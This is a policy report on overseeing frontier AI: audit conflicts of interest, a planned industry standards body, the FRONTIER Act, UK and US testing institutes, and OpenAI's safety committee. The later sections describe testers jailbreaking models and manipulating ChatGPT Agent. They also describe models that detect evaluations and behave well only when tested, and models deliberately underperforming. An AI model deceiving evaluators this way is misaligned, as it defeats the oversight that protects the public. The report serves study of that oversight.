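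The experiment cannot show which feature had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system was subject to all of them. A later paper by the same researchers suggests that more checking does not automatically help. When they doubled the rate of government inspections at a random set of Gujarat plants, compliance improved only slightly.

Set against the Gujarat reforms, the accord has very little:

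| Feature in Gujarat | White House accord | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No; each company hires its own | Standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | No | Urgent work on other ways to pay auditors |
| Back-checks | No | Independent funding to assess the quality of audits |
| Rewards for accuracy | No | An "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation |
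| A regulator that receives the report and can punish | No; the report goes to a board committee | Full reports to regulators in some cases |

To limit financial conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between an audit firm and an AI company, in either direction, as well as disclosure of financial ties. But they treat replacing company-paid audits only as an option to explore.

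The Gujarat result may not carry over fully to AI. The factories had to meet a numerical limit, and a second person with the same instrument could repeat a measurement within days. Most of what an AI auditor would examine has no such limit, so two honest auditors might disagree. Gujarat also had many interchangeable certified auditors, whereas few organisations can currently test whether a model would help to make a biological weapon. Choosing at random among unqualified firms would be worse than making a sensible choice. An AI auditor with a famous client also has more reputation to lose than a factory auditor in Gujarat, whose dishonesty hardly anyone outside the state would have heard about.

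Financial auditing offers some support for this more hopeful view. Listed companies pay their own auditors, and most audited accounts are reasonably reliable. But reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen, one of the world's most respected accounting firms, from approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, which was also paying it large consulting fees. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board is the model for the "auditor of auditors" in the proposal. Company-paid auditing seems to work in finance because others check the auditors and can punish them, and the accord also lacks these checks and penalties.

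Because AI risks are hard to measure, the conflict of interest is also more worrying in one respect. A Gujarat auditor who wanted to please a plant had to write down a false number, which a back-check could expose, whereas an AI auditor can please a company by choosing an easier test or a narrower scope, without writing anything false. A back-check for AI would have to examine those choices too. A second auditor could repeat a random sample of the first auditor's tests on a stored copy of the same model, then add a few tests the first left out.

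### The case for a voluntary start

Supporters of the accord can point first to its speed. The idea arose at a dinner, six companies signed the accord about a week later, and within another ten weeks they had agreed on dates for hiring auditors. Congress, by contrast, is at an impasse over AI. According to Duball, Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus had been hard to reach.

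Flexibility is a related advantage, since companies can replace an outdated test faster than Congress can amend a statute. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to update their standards, and the industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could turn the results into common rules. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, also welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

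A third argument is that voluntary audits prepare the way for compulsory ones. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports the signatories' statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into "laws or regulations". By then some firms would have auditing experience, and legislators could see which methods had failed. This is a good argument if the law does follow, though a voluntary scheme can also delay a law by making it look unnecessary. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". But Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, and Trump promised on the day of the signing never to stifle the technology.

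Critics doubt that the companies' interests are close enough to the public's for self-policing to work. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, pointed to the recent cases when companies' models hacked outside systems, and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm.

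Audits in Gujarat were compulsory and a regulator received every report, yet the auditors still misreported most of the plants that broke the limit for particulates. A law that only required AI companies to hire auditors could fail in the same way. The critics are right that somebody needs the power to punish a company for what an honest audit finds, since the threat of punishment probably made the worst polluters clean up. But the audit has to be honest first, and in Gujarat that depended on who picked the auditor, who paid and who checked the result.

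The six companies could change all three without waiting for Congress. They could pay into a common fund, let the task force choose each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, and set aside part of the money for back-checks. The cost would be trivial for companies this large. The arrangement would remain voluntary, so a company assigned a strict auditor could still withdraw, but it would have to do so publicly.

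## The industry standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Three of the six companies that signed the White House accord are also planning an organisation to write common safety standards and certify auditors. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted the federal government to oversee it. The companies now intend to go ahead without the government.

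### From Hassabis's essay to the current plan

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Hassabis, proposed an American body to test frontier models before release. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before launch. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

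The tests would measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological threats, and check for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write its own and keep them secret from the companies, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer.

Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

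In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

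The White House had drafted an executive order to create a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Zuckerberg and Huang soon afterwards promoted the White House accord. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch their own body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

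As 李 describes the plan, the Standards Authority would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- clarify how companies should carry out the voluntary pledges they have already made
- certify auditors

The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. A government institute already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

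### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

Hassabis and the three companies modeled the planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, licenses their staff and watches the markets for manipulation. Its members' fees fund it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

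Brokers obey FINRA because the law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join it, and expulsion puts a firm out of business. FINRA can also fine members and bar their staff from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
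|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by law | Not at first; later, to deploy a frontier model in the US | No; membership rules undecided |
| Can it fine them? | Yes | Not mentioned | Not set out |
| Can it stop them doing business? | Yes, by expulsion | Later, by failing a model | Not set out |
| Does a government agency supervise it? | Yes, the SEC | Yes | No |

The planned body would therefore set standards, as FINRA does, but so far the plan has none of the four features in the table, which make brokers obey FINRA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also notes that the enforcement powers remain unspecified.

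The lack of a supervisor could also cause legal trouble. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. American courts have protected some securities industry rules from antitrust claims because the SEC oversees them, but a slowdown that three AI companies coordinated through a private body would have no such protection. Courts are also wary of private bodies with the power to close a business. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. If the Standards Authority is ever to block other companies' models, it will probably need a government agency to oversee it.

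### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Other industries have tried policing themselves, with very different results. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a US commercial reactor is a member. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a week or two at each site, watching people work and reviewing records. INPO then grades the plant, and its president reveals the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

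Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one in 2000. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period and operators had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

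Joseph Rees's study *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) shows how much INPO depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For years, INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania that staff were running it badly, but little changed. In 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

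The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster. In 1984, a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main American trade association adopted the programme in 1988 and required its members to commit to codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. Companies assessed their own progress. During the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside verification and had no explicit penalties for companies that fell behind.

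In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They found no sign that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found, using data up to 2001, that members' plants polluted about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme. These were not randomised experiments, so companies that joined may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. But the two studies used different methods, and neither supports the claim that the programme cut pollution.

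In a companion study, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the same programme reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, AI companies may follow voluntary standards fairly well on preventing the theft of model weights, which seriously harms them, and less well on preventing strangers from misusing a model.

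Both the nuclear and chemical industries had just seen how one company's disaster could ruin the reputation of all the others, so shared fear does not explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO sent inspectors, its members faced consequences for bad grades, and a regulator could close a plant. Responsible Care had none of these in its early years. INPO's task was also easier in one respect, because most electricity companies at the time had local monopolies and lost nothing by sharing what they knew. AI companies compete for the same customers, as chemical companies did.

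On this evidence, the Standards Authority currently looks more like early Responsible Care than INPO. Independent tests before release would be a real improvement on self-assessment, but a company could fail a test and still release the model.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would put a regulator behind the industry's promises. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of companies, each of which also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

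| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
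| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

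The company would still choose and pay its verifier, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes several of the Gujarat remedies. The verifier would have to send its report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. An official could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings, which amounts to a back-check. Verifiers would lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had flagged the problem and the company had ignored their advice.

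The bill has weak points too. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a vague standard. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. That limit may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it removes a reason to be careful. The government could raise the thresholds in the table but not lower them, even if better training methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with less computing power.

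OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time it has backed a federal requirement for outside assessments, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* gives the company's reason, which is that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects, and its blueprint had asked Congress to copy recent state laws into federal law and then override the states, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. A federal law would also bind competitors that stayed out of the Standards Authority.

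The bill could give the authority's standards some legal force. It would require safety frameworks to include widely accepted industry practices, and auditors to use generally accepted methods. Standards that the leading companies had already adopted would be an obvious source for both. But none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

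### Capture by large companies and the burden on small ones

Critics reasonably worry that the companies will run the Standards Authority for their own benefit. The authority would certify the auditors who examine its founders and interpret pledges that those founders have already made. For example, it could have ruled on whether an "experimental" release of Gemini triggered Google's promise to publish a safety report, even though Google would have helped to set up the authority.

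Finding independent leaders will also be hard. 李 lists Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes as possible scientific advisers, though the group may not have approached everyone on its list. Both are respected safety researchers, but Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Barnes runs METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's work.

Hassabis answered the charge of capture by proposing a board with independent experts, tests that the companies could not see in advance, and federal oversight. The first two would help, but the companies have dropped the third. Federal oversight can also fail. Bernard Madoff had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and both that body and the SEC, which supervised it, missed his enormous fraud. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI, prefers licensed verifiers that compete under a public standard. Competition should produce better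 tests, provided that companies cannot pick the most lenient verifier. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that any outside testing will do little unless companies must fix the faults it finds.

The other complaint is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a small competitor out of business. Proponents reply that small companies would be exempt. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

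This reply seems right for most startups, since few will ever spend $1 billion on AI development. It is less convincing for a small company that catches up with the leaders cheaply. Hassabis would define frontier models by their test results, so the company would face the same review as Google with far less money to prepare for it. The FRONTIER Act defines its higher tiers by revenue and spending, so it would exempt the company from the audits even though the company's model could be just as dangerous as Google's.

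Developers who release their model weights have a further reason for concern, because they could not meet a standard that required companies to monitor their users. If business customers came to expect the authority's approval, such a standard could shut open models out of much of the market, even though membership was voluntary. Seats on the board would let these developers object before the rules were final. Hassabis offered them seats, but the September plan leaves membership undecided.

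## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The companies planning the Standards Authority have not decided whether it should test models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute and its smaller American counterpart already employ specialists to test frontier models before the public can use them. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so their testers do not depend on AI companies for future business, whereas the auditors in the White House accord will. But neither institute can require a company to hand over a model or to act on the findings.

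### Two institutes with very different resources

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, which The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November, and the Biden administration announced an American equivalent the same week. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, since the president's order on terminology in September 2026.

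| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A research organisation inside a government department; no law gives it access to models | A unit of the Commerce Department; relies on voluntary agreements |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Small, with recent departures and no permanent director |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary access to the leading companies' models | Voluntary agreements, the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 |
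| Main subjects | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and loss of control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign models |

The American budget and the comparison with Britain come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also reports that the Commerce Department hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

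Three of the centre's senior officials were also to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters think the change could bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear that political staff will soften findings that embarrass the industry. That fear is harder to dismiss because the centre has been silent since the summer, so nobody outside can compare its findings with the government's response.

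The British institute publishes more, but it has not always responded quickly to Parliament. In a September 2026 letter, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a meeting it had requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### One test from start to finish

Both institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this remains one of the better documented tests because the institutes published a joint report on it.

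1. **Access.** Anthropic gave the testers the model before its release. Its agreement with the American institute, two months old at the time, provided for access to major new models both before and after release.
2. **Tools.** The testers could question the model, connect it to software so that it could carry out tasks, and try to talk it past its refusals. They covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the safeguards.
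3. **Time.** The institutes said they had worked for a limited period with limited resources, and did not give the number of days.
4. **Readers.** Anthropic received the findings before the release. The public got the report four weeks after it.
5. **Editing.** The institutes published the report in their own names. They have not published the full terms on which they test, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company may ask for changes beyond the removal of trade secrets and dangerous details. For many other models, the public sees only a short account of the government's tests in the company's system card.
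6. **Delay.** Neither institute could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model on the day it chose.

In 2025 OpenAI gave the British testers deeper access. They could use prototype safeguards and a version of the model trained not to refuse requests, and they could read the private reasoning of the system that monitors users for biological threats. Someone attacking the public product would have to guess at all of these.

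Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, added a classified procedure in the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets a threshold for cyberattack capability and decides which models exceed it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a model first. The federation objects that one official both writes and applies the standard, and that no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes adding an assessment by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not take money from the developers they would assess.

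The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the text, the measures testers would use, or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. There are good reasons to keep the questions in a cyberattack test secret, but it is harder to see why the public should not know how long a test lasts or what happens to a model that does badly.

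Although the American testers cannot delay a release, the White House sometimes can. CNBC reported in July that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and was deciding which organisations could have new frontier models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to the copy of the report in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A company that depends on federal goodwill may treat a request much like an order. But a private request has no published criteria, and the company has no obvious way to appeal against it. The public also cannot tell whether a failed test prompted the request.

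### What the testers have found

In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American testers got past the safeguards they tried in most cases, and the British testers also succeeded. The best evidence that such findings lead to repairs comes from 2025, when the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for the user. The flaws looked harmless at first because of other protections, but when the testers combined them with a trick that manipulates the AI itself, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The product had already been released by then, so early access had not been enough to find the flaws in time.

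British government testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports that year on weaknesses in its biological safeguards, some of which the company had not known about. OpenAI changed its software and its enforcement rules in response. The testers also found a general method, previously unknown to Anthropic, for getting past one of that company's safeguards. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of just blocking the method.

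These accounts come largely from the companies, which have more reason to publicise weaknesses they have fixed than ones they have not. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. A count of the weaknesses that companies fixed before release would be more useful, and the institute could publish one without describing any of them.

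The institute has sometimes published findings about what a model can do. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the institute's April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed the model could exploit security weaknesses, and that other governments asked to learn from the institute's methods. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

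Three months later the institute lost some of that access. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which at first was available only to some American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without British tests (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later it emerged that this was because the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official explained that "they're American companies" and that the administration wanted to secure American systems first (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

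The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, though Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before news of the request broke. In September the British government said that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Still, three models from the two companies that had cooperated most closely with the institute apparently reached customers without being tested there, and no one had broken a rule.

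### When a model recognises the test

Even with full access, a tester who finds nothing wrong has weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. A model that always behaves well would produce the same test result as one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Testers can learn very little from a pass if deceptive models recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 models would deceive their users when they thought nobody would notice. If none of the models can recognise the test, and it catches 90 of the 100, then 910 models pass and 10 of those are deceptive. The chance that a model is deceptive falls from 10% before the test to about 1% after a pass. Now suppose that 80 of the deceptive models recognise the test and behave honestly during it. If the test catches 18 of the other 20, then 982 models pass and 82 of those are deceptive, so the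 chance after a pass is still about 8%.

A failed test is still strong evidence, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test would probably misbehave elsewhere too. Recognizing a test is also more likely to affect what a model chooses to do than what it can do, although a model could deliberately perform badly on a test of ability. Tests of safeguards are less affected, because they measure whether a human attacker gets the dangerous answer.

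Responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often mentioned that the model might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Outside testers cannot repeat this experiment if they can only send the model questions. To check for this effect, they need access to the model's internals or to records of how it behaves with real users, and they currently get either only when a company agrees.

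At the end of November, the British institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

### Whether testers should have legal powers

September's interruption is the most obvious argument for a law. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the wider case in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and the committee found ten gaps, including no right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A company could still release a model after a tester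 found that one of its safeguards did not work.

The case against giving the testers enforcement powers rests partly on trust. OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes and private reasoning in 2025 because it expected help with them. If the testers could also fine the company, its lawyers might hand over only what the law required. This risk is real but easy to exaggerate. Bank supervisors see confidential records every day and can also punish the banks. A law could set a minimum level of access without preventing a company from offering more.

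Law is also slow. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told The Star that she worries about the speed of the technology relative to institutions "like governments that have to respond". The institute began testing within months of its creation, whereas Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models and had passed no such law by late 2026. This slowness is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but not to leave out a duty to provide access, which would not need rewriting with each new model.

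The British government has so far responded by regulating AI where people use it. In a parliamentary exchange in May, transcribed by Westminster Brief, a minister pointed to existing rules of that kind and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Such rules may protect chatbot users, but they would not have got the institute a copy of Mythos 5.1. In October the government announced a package of AI security measures, including planned changes to legislation that Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, calls "tweaks". A month later, the committee still listed access among the gaps.

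A stronger British law would still have limits, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China. Parliament could ban companies from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it. For Opus 5.5, that would have forced Anthropic to choose between complying with the White House's request and selling to British customers, and Britain might only have got the model later. The ban would not have affected Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. The European Union, whose AI Act lets regulators demand access to models, has more bargaining power because its market is much larger. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, which could help if it included a right to test.

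Congress has far more leverage over American companies. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce, whose department contains CAISSI, suspend a dangerous model. But private verifiers would do the regular assessments, so the centre might not see more models than it does now. The centre would also need a larger budget and a permanent director before the secretary could rely on it in an emergency.

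Legislators could give a testing institute the power to investigate without the power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department. A testing institute could work similarly, with a legal right to examine a frontier model before it goes on sale and to publish its findings. The company would have to respond publicly before releasing the model, and a separate regulator would decide whether the response was adequate.

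## Safety committees and trusts inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike government testers, some people inside AI companies can stop the release of a model. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit parent can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust can choose most of the company's directors, who can give orders to the chief executive or replace him. Either body could make its company keep a promise it would rather break, if the body's members hear about the problem in time and nobody can overrule them.

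### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. On 17 November that year, four of the six directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

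The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The crisis also put in doubt a planned share sale from which many employees stood to make money. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

People who were there still disagree about whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, an expert on nonprofit law testified that a board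 could not accept such conduct if it had occurred. In 2023, the board had no committee of its own to review releases. Its strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive, but when it dismissed Altman, it could not prevent his return.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, according to Morris (2024). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new version as an independent oversight committee of the board.

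Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The Decoder listed the other members in September 2024 as Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. D'Angelo is the only director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and kept his seat.

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government's testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says he will take no part there in model evaluations or anything else involving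 OpenAI.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee then oversees their decision.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 to raise money more easily. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have contested the change. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists some, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI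 signed, gives a longer list. The table combines the main commitments from both.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What its boards still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | The committee can halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | Whether to halt any particular model |
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Whether a particular release serves the mission |
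| Independence | The committee's chair and at least one other nonprofit director stay off the company's board | Whether the other nonprofit directors sit on both boards |
| Control | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares | Whether to give up those shares |
| Changes | California receives advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or of mission | Whether to go ahead after giving notice |
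| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission every year, and its leaders meet the California attorney general's office regularly | How much the report reveals about the committee's work |

California's attorney general can sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for breaking the agreement, and neither side can end it alone. The agreement sets no fines, though a court could order OpenAI to comply. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Members of the public are not parties to either arrangement, so they cannot sue under them. The company also had to sign a contract, which the nonprofit could enforce, giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

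The attorneys general can therefore require OpenAI to keep a committee with the power to halt a release, but they cannot make the committee use that power. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is also hard to enforce. A director who wants to release a model for the money can say, perhaps sincerely, that people will benefit from having it, and this would be hard to disprove in court.

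The conditions still matter because they limit what OpenAI's board can do unchecked. Before the agreement, the board could have moved the committee into the business or abolished it without asking anyone, but it would now have to explain that decision to an attorney general who could sue. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, describes the conditions as giving the attorneys general "additional hooks" into the company.

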